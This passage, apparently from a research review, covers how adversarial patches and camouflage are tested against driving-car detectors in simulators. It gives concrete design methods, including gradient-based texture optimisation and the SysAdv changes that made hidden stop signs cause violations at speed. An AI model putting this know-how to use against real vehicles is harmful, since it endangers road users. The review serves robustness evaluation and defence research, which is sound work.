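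Liu and colleagues also show why it helps to change one factor at a time. They tested a defence that removes the background from a video. It removed the patch too when the camera was still, but became largely ineffective when they changed one setting to make the camera jitter slightly. Changing only the camera's motion would have been very difficult outdoors.

### How a score leads back to a texture

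Researchers also use renderers to design attacks. Let T be the texture, I the rendered image and s the detector's score for the object. To lower s efficiently, an optimiser needs to know how s responds to each point of T:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial T}$$

The first factor is how the score changes with each pixel, which the detector supplies as in any white-box attack. The second is how each pixel changes with the texture, and a renderer that can calculate this is called differentiable. Suppose a texture point lies in shade, so that its pixel has 0.4 times the point's brightness, and the score falls by 0.5 for each unit of brightness added to that pixel. The product of the two factors is −0.2, so brightening the point by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.02. The optimiser repeats this calculation for every visible point over many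 views.

Unreal and CARLA output finished images but not gradients, which show how changing an object's texture would change each pixel. *R-PGA* (2026) describes how researchers got around this. One group trained a neural network to imitate the renderer, and another used a genetic algorithm, which tries many textures and combines the best to make new ones. More recent studies use differentiable renderers, which provide gradients but usually lack a game engine's weather and traffic.

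The renderer also affects the resulting attack. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) explains that texture updates made at different distances can be inconsistent, because a distant car fills only a few pixels and normally only the texture points that land on a pixel get updated. The paper's method spreads each update to neighbouring points to correct this.

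### Four groups of test sets built on CARLA

*CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues) presents a tool for generating attack datasets. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) focus on object detectors. DARPA (2021), the US military's research agency, describes Armory, the public test platform for its GARD programme on defences against deceptive inputs. Armory uses datasets made by the non-profit research organisation MITRE.

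| Test set | Attacks | Models | Conditions | How the attack enters the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA-GeAR | Patches at nine billboard sites and on a truck | 7 models for 4 tasks | 50 images per test, clear noon | Rendered with the scene |
| PADetBench | 23 published attacks | 48 detectors | 10 weathers, 5 distances, 16 viewing directions | Rendered with the scene |
| Vehicle-detection benchmark of 2023 | 3 camouflages covering a car | 3 detectors | 8 scenes, 3 weathers in 7 of them | A second renderer draws the car, and software pastes it in |
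| GARD detection sets | 2 patch attacks | Detectors using colour, or colour and depth | 15 to 31 images per reported test | Pasted over a green placeholder, with lighting correction |

CARLA-GeAR (Nesti et al.) has the best controls. It renders each test three times from the same random seed, once with a patch designed to fool the model, once with a random patch, and once with no patch. The images are otherwise identical, so the effect of the designed pattern can be separated from the effect of putting any bright patch on a billboard.

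They used the sets mainly to test defences. Three methods for spotting patches worked well in most situations, but all three did poorly at two billboard sites and behind the truck. For one model that labels every pixel, the patch had little effect in six of the ten situations, and in those the masking defences made the model perform worse. None of the attacks was adaptive, so the defences may be weaker than these results suggest. Other researchers have reused the scenes. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), for example, tests its defence at one of the double-billboard sites.

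PADetBench is much larger, with 7,200 matched images for each attack and 8,256 groups of experiments. Lian and colleagues define attack success as the relative loss of a detection measure, usually recall, which is the share of real objects that the detector finds:

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

If recall falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the attack success rate is 50%. Average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles and by less than 20% for people. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because vehicle attacks usually cover the whole 3D surface, whereas most attacks on person detection use flat patches. The best vehicle attack had a success rate above 70%, but others never reached 20%. The attacks were also less effective than in their original papers, which Lian and colleagues attribute to newer detectors and a wider range of conditions.

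Most of the attacks failed against recent detectors such as the YOLO series. But Lian and colleagues used the published textures unchanged, so many of these tests were transfer attacks from older models. Newer detectors may be no harder to attack than older ones when the textures are designed against them.

In the 2023 benchmark, the three camouflages lowered average precision by 13.4 points for YOLOv3, 9.3 for Faster R-CNN and 6.8 for YOLOv6. Some of the individual results behind these averages were strange. In one scene with a car turning left at noon, YOLOv3 scored 42.2 on the ordinary car and between 55.8 and 69.6 on the camouflaged ones. An attack shouldn't make a car easier to detect, so something else in the image, such as contrast with the background, probably affected the score. The detectors may also have responded to the boundary between the car and its surroundings, which came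 from different renderers.

The GARD results come from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* and two companion pages on tracking, *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*. The table gives the results without a defence, and all measures run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Measure | No patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level detection, colour | mAP | 0.79 | 0.38 |
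| Street-level detection, colour and depth | mAP | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Overhead detection, colour | mAP | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Tracking one pedestrian | Overlap with the true box | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Tracking several pedestrians | HOTA, which combines detection and tracking accuracy | 0.55 | 0.32 |

These tests are small, with 15 or 20 images for detection and 20 videos for each tracking task. In the street-level colour test, the share of real objects found fell only from 82% to 57%, but false detections rose from about 4 per image to 43. The mAP score combines these two kinds of error, although detecting phantom objects causes different problems for a car than missing a pedestrian. The results also depended on the attack: another patch method lowered the same detector's mAP only from 0.79 to 0.72, and a study that used only this method would have made the detector look robust.

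### UNDREAM and ALLUDE

Two recent systems try to combine Unreal's realism with differentiable rendering. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, UNDREAM. Unreal draws the scene, and UNDREAM calculates how the detector's score depends on each pixel. Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer with a matching copy of the object and camera, then uses that result to work out how to change the object's texture. Unreal renders the object with the new texture, and the cycle repeats.

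This avoids the errors of pasting, but the gradient still comes from Mitsuba's copy of the scene. Mitsuba doesn't support complex weather, so the gradient probably leaves out much of what fog or rain does to the Unreal image. In the demonstration, an attack that could change the texture without limit lowered a detector's mAP from 100% to 6.9%. The method can therefore find strong textures inside the simulator, but Phute and colleagues did not manufacture any of the objects and photograph them.

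Its successor allows 5,400 combinations of object, camera path, weather, attack algorithm and detector. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 of them and excluded 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack pushed mAP below 0.5 in 40 of the remaining 86 (46.5%).

The attack's success depended most on the object. It succeeded in all 8 tests on traffic lights and 8 of 10 on buses, but only 3 of 10 on stop signs, 1 of 10 on pedestrians and none of 10 on fire hydrants. Detectors may recognise people and hydrants mainly by their outline, which a texture can't change. The camera path had the next largest effect. The attack succeeded in 78% of tests with a fixed raised camera and 20% when the camera flew over the object.

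The results were 56% for Faster R-CNN, 48% for DETR and 38% for the much newer YOLOv11, but the differences were not statistically significant. Here the optimiser designed each texture for the detector under test. The 86 tests may have been too few to detect a real difference, but the result gives some support to the suspicion that PADetBench overstates the robustness of newer models.

Weather had no significant effect either, but each texture was tested in the weather it was designed for. A second experiment removed this advantage by testing fixed textures on one car in many conditions. The textures included three published camouflages (CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA) and a texture that ALLUDE had designed for DETR, the detector under test. The table shows mAP for some of these conditions. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

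| Condition | Ordinary car | Random pattern | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tight orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
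| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Phute and colleagues emphasise that ALLUDE's texture hid the car in every weather and that all the textures weakened when the camera moved, but the results for the random pattern are at least as interesting. It hid the car completely at night and almost completely at dusk, so CAMOU's and FCA's success in the dark is not evidence that their designs work. With a moving camera, ALLUDE's texture did no better than the random one on any of the three paths, although the optimiser had full access to the detector. Only RAUCA beat the random pattern on all three. These findings would not have emerged if the attacks had been compared only with an ordinary car.

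### Rebuilding real places from photographs

Streets in CARLA don't correspond to real ones, so nobody can check a result at the actual location. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs real places using 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs to photographs taken from many sides. Software can then draw the place from positions where nobody took a picture.

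The patch starts as a change to a single view. The software then adds it to the scene by recolouring blobs on the sign's surface and adding finer ones for the pattern. It keeps the blobs close to the surface because otherwise the patch might look right from the original position but float in front of the sign from anywhere else.

Yuan and Zhang argue that a single success rate is the wrong result to report. They measure the patch's operational envelope, which is the set of conditions in which it works:

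$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here θ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings, Θ is the set of conditions tested, and S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

They also checked the renders against photographs of real objects. They printed patches, attached them to three road signs and four household or office objects, and took about 305 photographs of each object. They then rendered the scene from each photograph's estimated camera position. As a baseline, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a clean render. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. An attack succeeds if an image classifier outputs the label the attacker chose.

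| Distance | Angle from the front | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
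| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

Yuan and Zhang call the overall match 99.3% consistent because the two totals differ by only 0.7 percentage points. This overstates the match, since errors in different rows cancel out in the totals. The average gap across the eight rows is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19 for the pasted patch. The measure also compares only rates, so it could be high even if renders and photographs gave different results on many individual views.

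AdvScene's clearest advantage is close up and at a steep angle, where the pasted patch succeeded 60% of the time and the real one almost never. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimated the attack's success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, and the pasted patch matched the photographs better. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the reconstruction or camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. They base their main conclusions on shorter distances. This is a serious limitation for driving, since a car has to detect a sign from much further away.

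They then rendered 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 Waymo driving scenes with traffic signs, from about 2,450 views each. Targeted attacks on the everyday objects worked best near the view they were designed for and weakened quickly as the camera moved away from it. In the driving scenes, attacks meant to hide signs lost their effect sooner, and moving the camera in one direction often weakened them more than moving it in the other. The driving results are less certain than those for everyday objects because the physical check used a classifier at short range, while the Waymo tests used object detectors.

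### Does photorealism make a result trustworthy?

Realistic rendering helps reproduce shadows, angles and objects that block the view, but a detector may depend on details that people don't notice when they judge whether an image looks real. Nesti and colleagues used CARLA's most photorealistic town and still had to adjust three of their models to CARLA images, because the scenes differed too much from the real ones in the models' training data. They warn that it's unclear how far their results carry over to real roads.

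One weakness of rendered scenes is that they can show colours no printer can reproduce. Many attack methods therefore add a penalty for unprintable colours. Yuan and Zhang varied this penalty and found that it hardly changed where the attack worked. But they tested this in rendered scenes, where the patch keeps its exact colours whether or not a printer could produce them. Their experiment suggests that the penalty weakens an attack only slightly, but it doesn't show how well an attack works once the patch is printed.

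*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) uses a simulated car with a surface similar to car paint, but a printed sticker may reflect light differently. *RAUCA* (2024), which introduced the strongest published camouflage in the ALLUDE comparison, includes a physical test with printed textures stuck on 1:12 model cars and photographed with a phone at different times of day. This tests real ink and light, but not a full-size car at driving distances.

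A real camera also rebuilds the colours from its sensor data, sets the exposure, reduces noise and usually compresses the image, and any of these steps can weaken a fine pattern. Yuan and Zhang list sensor processing, motion blur and print defects among the factors they didn't test. The computer's operating system can also change the rendered image. Phute and colleagues found that Unreal on Windows automatically applies gamma encoding, the standard brightness curve for screens, while Linux servers without a display save the image without it. A surface with a brightness of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be stored as about 0.48 on Windows and 0.20 on Linux, so the detector would get a much darker image of the same scene on the server. ALLUDE includes a setting to correct this.

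Finally, an optimiser can lower the score by exploiting flaws in the renderer. If the researcher designs and tests a texture with the same software, a pattern that exploits such a flaw looks like a successful attack. Testing it in another renderer can expose this. The ALLUDE comparison did so for the three published camouflages, which ranked in the same order as in the RAUCA paper, with RAUCA strongest and CAMOU weakest. This is some evidence that rankings carry over between renderers, but CARLA and ALLUDE both use Unreal, so they may share some flaws.

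A poor renderer can also make an attack look too weak. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that the strength of a physical attack depends largely on how well the differentiable renderer reproduces real scenes. If a printed camouflage fails on the road, the detector may be robust, or the attacker may have used a crude renderer.

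## Closed-loop driving simulators

A closed-loop simulator connects the driving software to a simulated car rather than moving a camera along a fixed path, so a missed stop sign can make the car stop late or crash, or have no effect. Researchers can let the car crash without danger, then repeat the approach to the sign with a different speed, tracker or attack.

### One simulation cycle

A simulator advances in short time steps. The world state s contains the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, as well as the lights, the weather and the objects along the road. In each step, the simulated sensors turn this state into readings o, the driving stack π turns the readings into commands a, and a model of the car's motion computes the next state:

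$$o_t = g(s_t) \qquad a_t = \pi(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, b_t)$$

The sensor simulation is g, the motion model is f, and b stands for the actions of other road users. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a stop line at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), and the simulator runs 20 steps a second. The camera image shows the stop sign, the detector detects it, and the planner outputs a command to brake at 6 m/s². After one step the car is 0.66 metres closer and 0.3 m/s slower, and the renderer draws the next image from the new position.

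An attack can enter at any of these points. A patch on a sign changes the state s, so the patch appears in every later image at the right size and angle. A sensor attack changes the readings o before they reach the stack. A backdoor, which an attacker plants during training, changes the stack π. A hostile driver controls part of b. Shen and colleagues' platform, PASS, has separate interfaces for physical attacks, sensor attacks and changes to the software.

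Simulated sensor attacks usually assume that the attacker's equipment works. Shen and colleagues describe studies that simulate laser attacks on LiDAR by adding points to its data, and false satellite signals by supplying any position the attacker chooses. Such tests can show how the car would respond to the false readings, but not whether anyone could produce them on a moving car.

Many simulators can pause the simulation until the driving stack has finished computing, which can make a slow stack look safer than it is. On a real road, a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

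### Four simulators and their status

| Simulator | Main strength | Software often tested in it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Detailed scenes, many sensors, scripted traffic | Autoware, Apollo, end-to-end and vision-language models | Maintained, version 1.0 current in late 2026 |
| SVL (LGSVL) | Ready connections to complete stacks | Apollo, Autoware | Discontinued in 2022 |
| BeamNG | Realistic vehicle physics and crash damage | Lane-keeping systems, end-to-end models | Maintained commercial product |
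| MetaDrive | Fast, with generated roads or imported real traffic | Drivers trained by reinforcement learning, openpilot | Open source, updated less often than CARLA |

Autoware and Baidu's Apollo are open-source modular stacks for highly automated driving. Openpilot, made by comma.ai, is a Level 2 system that people install in their own cars.

CARLA is the usual choice for end-to-end models. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) used it to compare a modular stack with two learned drivers, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The current version runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, and CARLA's documentation lists two complete stacks supported in closed loop, Autoware and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super. TIER IV (2026), the company behind Autoware, announced in November that it had contributed to the Autoware support. The documentation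 also includes 79 tested procedures that an AI coding assistant can use to install CARLA, run it and write scenarios. These could reduce the engineering work, which is one reason researchers have avoided system-level tests.

Published studies often use older versions of CARLA, whose images can look quite different, so a camera attack that works in one version needs retesting in another. The 0.9 series uses Unreal Engine 4.26, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025) added an NVIDIA model that restyles the simulator's images from a text prompt.

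SVL's discontinuation is more of a problem for this field because both of the main stop-sign studies described below ran on it. The electronics company LG stopped developing SVL at the start of 2022 and later closed the online service that supplied its maps and vehicles, so repeating those studies now takes extra work. The PASS project page also offers the platform's code only to invited collaborators, although the paper promised to release all of it.

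BeamNG models a car as a flexible structure that bends and breaks, which is useful when the result depends on tyre grip or the force of a crash. MetaDrive has simpler graphics but runs quickly, so it suits tests of planning in thousands of traffic situations better than tests of a printed patch.

### Three stop-sign attacks in PASS

Shen and colleagues placed a stop sign at an intersection on a straight city road and let a modular stack drive towards it. They tested five speeds from 10 to 30 mph in sunny, cloudy and rainy weather at sunrise, noon and sunset, for a total of 45 combinations. The stack included an object detector, a tracker, a planner and a controller, and was tested in three versions that differed in their use of map data and sensor fusion.

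All three attacks aimed to hide the sign, and all had high success rates against the detector. ShapeShifter, a pattern printed across the sign's face, made the detector miss the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. Its highest miss rate over 50 consecutive frames was close to 100% in every combination tested. Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which uses stickers, and the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB) both reached 100% on the same measure at 10 mph.

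RP2 and SIB caused no violation in any combination. ShapeShifter made the car run the sign, but only at 10 mph. The tracker had registered the sign before the attacks became effective, and it kept the track long enough for the car to stop.

Speed mattered because the tracker's recommended settings delete a track only after two seconds without a match. At a constant 10 mph, a car covers the last 10 metres in 2.2 seconds, just long enough for the tracker to delete the track. It takes 1.5 seconds at 15 mph and 0.75 seconds at 30 mph. A braking car takes longer to cover that distance, so this rough calculation explains why the attack works better at low speeds but doesn't predict the exact speed at which it stops working.

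The evidence for SIB is weaker than for the other two. According to the project page, the team couldn't reproduce the attack, so they made the detector fail at random at the rates published in the original paper. SIB's high detection score was therefore an input to the experiment, and the simulated weather and light probably had no effect on it.

Attacks can succeed against a tracker when their designers take the tracker into account. *PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest on an early version of the platform in which teams designed patches for the side of a truck and scored only if the car crashed into it. One patch fooled the detector more than 60% of the time but failed because of the tracker. A few others hid the truck over enough consecutive frames to cause a collision. These successes don't contradict the stop-sign results, because the side of a truck has much more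 room for a pattern than a stop sign.

### Five attacks and no violations

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of unrealistic rendering by measuring detection rates on real footage. They printed full-size signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this distance into nine ranges, measured the detection rate in each from at least 400 frames, and applied these rates to the simulated detections in SVL.

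The rest of the stack combined a standard tracker with a planner from Apollo and speed control from openpilot. The table shows the five pairings of attack and detector. FTE is a more recent attack on sign detectors.

| Attack | Detector | Share of frames in which the attack hid the sign | Violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0 of 30 runs |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0 of 30 runs |
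| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0 of 30 runs |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0 of 30 runs |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0 of 30 runs |

Each pairing had ten runs at each speed, too few to rule out a true rate as high as 26%. The limit would fall to 2% if all 150 runs had the same underlying risk, but the pairings and speeds clearly differ, so the lower figure is too optimistic.

Wang and colleagues report that the car always stopped at an unaltered sign. In a later experiment, they say they include only cases with no violations at an unaltered sign, and they leave out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, which is about the braking distance at 35 mph, so it's unclear how the car stopped in time in the first experiment.

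### How unlikely is a long run of misses?

In the SIB attack on YOLOv3, the detector reported the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, the last stretch before a car at 30 mph has to brake. The car covers these 5 metres in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames at an assumed 20 frames a second. If each frame has an independent 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all seven is:

$$0.096^7 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

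That is about one in 13 million. However, an attack can stop the tracker from registering the sign without hiding it in every frame. With the recommended settings, the tracker needs four detections in a row at this frame rate. The chance of getting them somewhere in seven frames is:

$$0.904^4 \times (1 + 3 \times 0.096) \approx 0.86$$

The run of four can start in the first frame, or in any of the next three if the frame just before it was a miss. This leaves a 14% chance that no track forms in this stretch. The overall risk is somewhat lower because the car may have registered the sign from further away. Even if the risk were 14% in every test run, the chance of seeing no violations in ten test runs would be about 22%.

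Like the simulation, both calculations treat frames as independent, although real misses cluster. In the most extreme case, the detector would miss every frame in 9.6% of approaches and none in the rest. The average detection rate would still be 90.4%, but the chance of seven misses in a row would be 9.6% instead of one in 13 million. The true chance must lie between these limits, but it can't be worked out from the average alone.

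Clustering doesn't always help the attacker, though. In the same extreme case, the tracker would get its four detections in a row in 90.4% of approaches, slightly more often than with independent frames. Researchers could avoid the assumption by feeding the detector's results into the tracker in the order the camera recorded the frames.

### SysAdv, an attack designed around the whole car

Wang and colleagues then asked why the attacks had failed and designed a method called SysAdv to correct two weaknesses. The first was how the older attacks chose the sign's size during training. They practised on small and large signs equally often, but an approaching car sees a small sign for much longer. For a sign of real size L at distance D, seen through a lens of focal length f, the size s in the image and the number of frames at that size are:

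$$s = \frac{fL}{D} \qquad\qquad \text{frames at size } s \;\propto\; \frac{1}{s^2}$$

As a car approaches a sign at constant speed, the sign takes twice as many frames to grow from 30 to 60 pixels as from 60 to 120. SysAdv samples training sizes in these proportions. Sampling sizes uniformly would instead give the second range twice as many training examples as the first.

The second weakness of the older attacks was that they also targeted distances that don't matter. Once the car is closer to the sign than its braking distance, hiding the sign can't prevent a stop that has already begun, and beyond a certain distance the detector misses even a clean sign. SysAdv concentrates on the range between the two. The table compares the original attacks with the new versions.

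| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, SysAdv | Frame-level success, original | Frame-level success, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% | 71.2% | 87.8% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% | 41.0% | 62.3% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% | 41.0% | 62.3% |
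| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% | 41.0% | 62.3% |

The violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average. In one of the six cases, YOLOv5 at 25 mph, the attack failed until the team added a term that makes the pattern smoother. Changing only the sign sizes raised the average rate by 20 points, and changing only the distance range raised it by 28, so most of the gain required both changes.

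The original RP2 attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames but caused no violations. The new attack on YOLOv5 hid it in only 62.3%, but at 35 mph every car ran the sign. The outcomes differed because of the distances at which the detector missed the sign. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to brake, and the new pattern was highly effective between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph the car can wait until about 10 metres from the sign to brake, and between 10 and 15 metres the pattern, before smoothing, hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames.

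This also explains why the two studies' results on speed seem to conflict. ShapeShifter in PASS worked best close to the sign and needed a slow car to have enough time to work. SysAdv works best from further away and is more dangerous to a fast car, which has to decide earlier. Testing at a single speed could have made either attack look harmless.

The result also depends on the car's settings. When Wang and colleagues tried other trackers and gentler braking at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and SysAdv in about 98%. The original attack succeeded only when the car braked gently, at 3.4 m/s². At that rate the car needs 36 metres to stop, and between 35 and 40 metres YOLOv5 detected even the clean sign in only a quarter of frames. There is no clean-sign result for these settings, so the attack may not have caused some of the violations.

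Most of the attacks were harmless, except those involving pedestrians. An existing T-shirt design that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and SysAdv's changes to the design raised this to 82%. The results again include no runs with an ordinary T-shirt, so they don't show how many of the collisions the design itself caused.

The same research group at the University of California, Irvine, was involved in both stop-sign studies, and both used SVL and similar trackers. Both found that detection scores poorly predict how the car drives, but because of this overlap, they aren't independent confirmation of how often an attack would fail.

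### Attacks through other road users

A simulated car can also crash because of how another driver behaves, and researchers have used this to search for dangerous situations that rarely occur in recorded traffic. For *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues built the SSAD testbed on CARLA. They trained a hostile driver by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for approaching a point where its path would cross the test car's and penalising it for hitting anyone else.

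The table shows the share of routes that ended in a collision on two CARLA maps. Autopilot is CARLA's built-in rule-based driver, and PPO is a driver trained by reinforcement learning.

| Driver under test | Surrounding traffic | Town02 | Town05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Ordinary | 1% | 0% |
| Autopilot | Hostile | 17% | 21% |
| PPO | Ordinary | 34% | 11% |
| PPO | Hostile | 81% | 59% |

The hostile traffic raised the PPO driver's collision rate by nearly 50 percentage points on both maps. But PPO already crashed on a third of the Town02 routes in ordinary traffic. The rule-based driver reads the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator and still crashed on about a fifth of the routes, which suggests that some of the collisions were hard to avoid even with perfect perception. A test needs a competent reference driver on the same routes to separate unavoidable crashes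 from mistakes.

These crashes are generated hazards, meaning dangerous situations that an algorithm found by searching for cases where the car fails. An attack also needs a stated attacker with a goal, some knowledge of the target and limited means. A person who deliberately cuts in front of another car can cause a crash without knowing anything about its software, and might do the same to a human driver. The attacks on trajectory prediction in Zhang and colleagues' survey are more specific, because the attacker chooses a path that misleads the victim's software.

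The literature uses "adversarial" for both, so results are easy to misread. The hostile driver learned by practising in the simulator, and SSAD doesn't limit it to what a human attacker could know or do, so the 81% collision rate isn't the probability that an attacker would succeed on a road.

### Test suites that stop short of the full test

SSAD also includes attacks on detectors, either digital or through patches and camouflage on simulated vehicles. In one test on CARLA's Town04 map, an adversarial patch lowered YOLOv5's average precision for cars from 99.8 to 16.5. A random patch lowered it to 24.3, so most of the loss came from covering the car with any bright pattern. Li, Liu and colleagues didn't measure how either patch would affect a car's driving, because their driving tests used hostile traffic instead.

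Later in 2025, some of the same researchers built a larger suite, *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It contains 70 driving tests based on standards and official test programmes, including ISO 34504 and Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme. A user can add 20 kinds of natural corruption to each test, or attack the pixels, the objects in the scene or the training data. The team used eight of the tests in its experiments, including a pedestrian suddenly crossing the road and a car cutting in.

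YOLOv5's average precision fell from 0.895 to 0.723 with a patch and to 0.742 with camouflage. The effect varied a lot between tests. The patch more than halved the score when a car approached from the opposite direction, but had no effect in the right-turn test. Among the pixel attacks, PGD unexpectedly did less damage than the simpler, one-step FGSM in six of the eight tests. This suggests that poor settings weakened PGD, so the scores may overstate the detector's robustness.

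Li, Wang and colleagues also ran four complete driving models without the attacks. LMDrive, which uses a vision-language model, got the highest driving score, 63.8 out of 100, ahead of the end-to-end models UniAD (54.4), VAD (53.7) and TransFuser (49.2). LMDrive also committed no infractions, which the researchers attribute to its understanding of scenes. But it completed only 2% of the route in both the pedestrian and the cut-in test, and a car that hardly moves has few opportunities to break a rule, so its score reflects the scoring method more than safe driving.

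Scores from different CARLA studies may also follow different rules. The penalty formula printed for Safety2Drive is:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Here n is the number of infractions of each type and c is the weight of that type, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores 80 / 2.4 = 33. It would score 28 under the multiplying rule that Sahu and colleagues use. A difference of a few points between studies may therefore come from the formula.

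Safety2Drive and SSAD can both attack a detector and measure collisions, which covers most of what a system-level attack test requires. In their published experiments, however, neither team attacked a model's cameras and then scored how it drove. The attack and collision results come from separate experiments, so they don't show that attacks cause crashes.

### End-to-end and vision-language models

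*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides the clearest recent closed-loop results on how end-to-end models handle unfamiliar scenes. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something absent from the models' training data, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. The difference in score measures the effect of that change. The table shows the share of routes each model completed successfully, averaged over three repetitions.

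| Model | Type | Familiar scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | End-to-end, one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | End-to-end, six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Vision-language, six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | End-to-end, six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | Vision-language, one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | End-to-end, camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% |
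| PlanT 2.0 | Learned planner, given true positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D | Hand-written rules, given true positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The seven learned models lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. The rule-based driver lost almost nothing, which confirms that a competent driver could handle nearly all of the changed routes. SSAD lacks such a check. Language training gave no clear protection. SimLingo lost 30.6% of its success rate and Orion lost 11.5%, though Orion's success rate was much lower to begin with.

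One test put textures such as snow and stickers on stop signs. Three of the four strongest models were unaffected. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs but stopped too far before the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction, so its stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of routes. An infraction count can therefore mix up a car that drives through an intersection with one that stops early, and researchers also need to look at the recorded runs.

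The most dramatic failure involved a wall across the road, which in four of five cases carried a large printed picture of a road. The four strongest models fell from nearly perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, whose LiDAR measures the distance to a surface whatever is printed on it. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that some models steered along the road in the picture. But the picture can't be the only cause, because a score of zero means the models also failed in the fifth case. They had probably never learned to stop for a wall.

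Anyone could in principle put up such a wall or cover a sign with stickers, but Gerstenecker and colleagues were testing how well models generalise. They didn't specify an attacker or search for the worst picture or texture. The stop-sign result is therefore little evidence about whether a model would resist a pattern designed against it, but the wall result shows that a model may fail seriously even without such a pattern.

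Newer simulators reduce dependence on CARLA's artificial streets. NVIDIA's AlpaSim uses neural networks to render realistic camera views as the car moves. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from the research group KE:SAI, announced a public competition based on AlpaSim. The group had previously relied on NAVSIM, which follows a planned path for a few seconds without letting the model react to what happens. NAVSIM can penalise a plan that leaves the road, but it can't show whether a model would recover from an early error caused by an attack.

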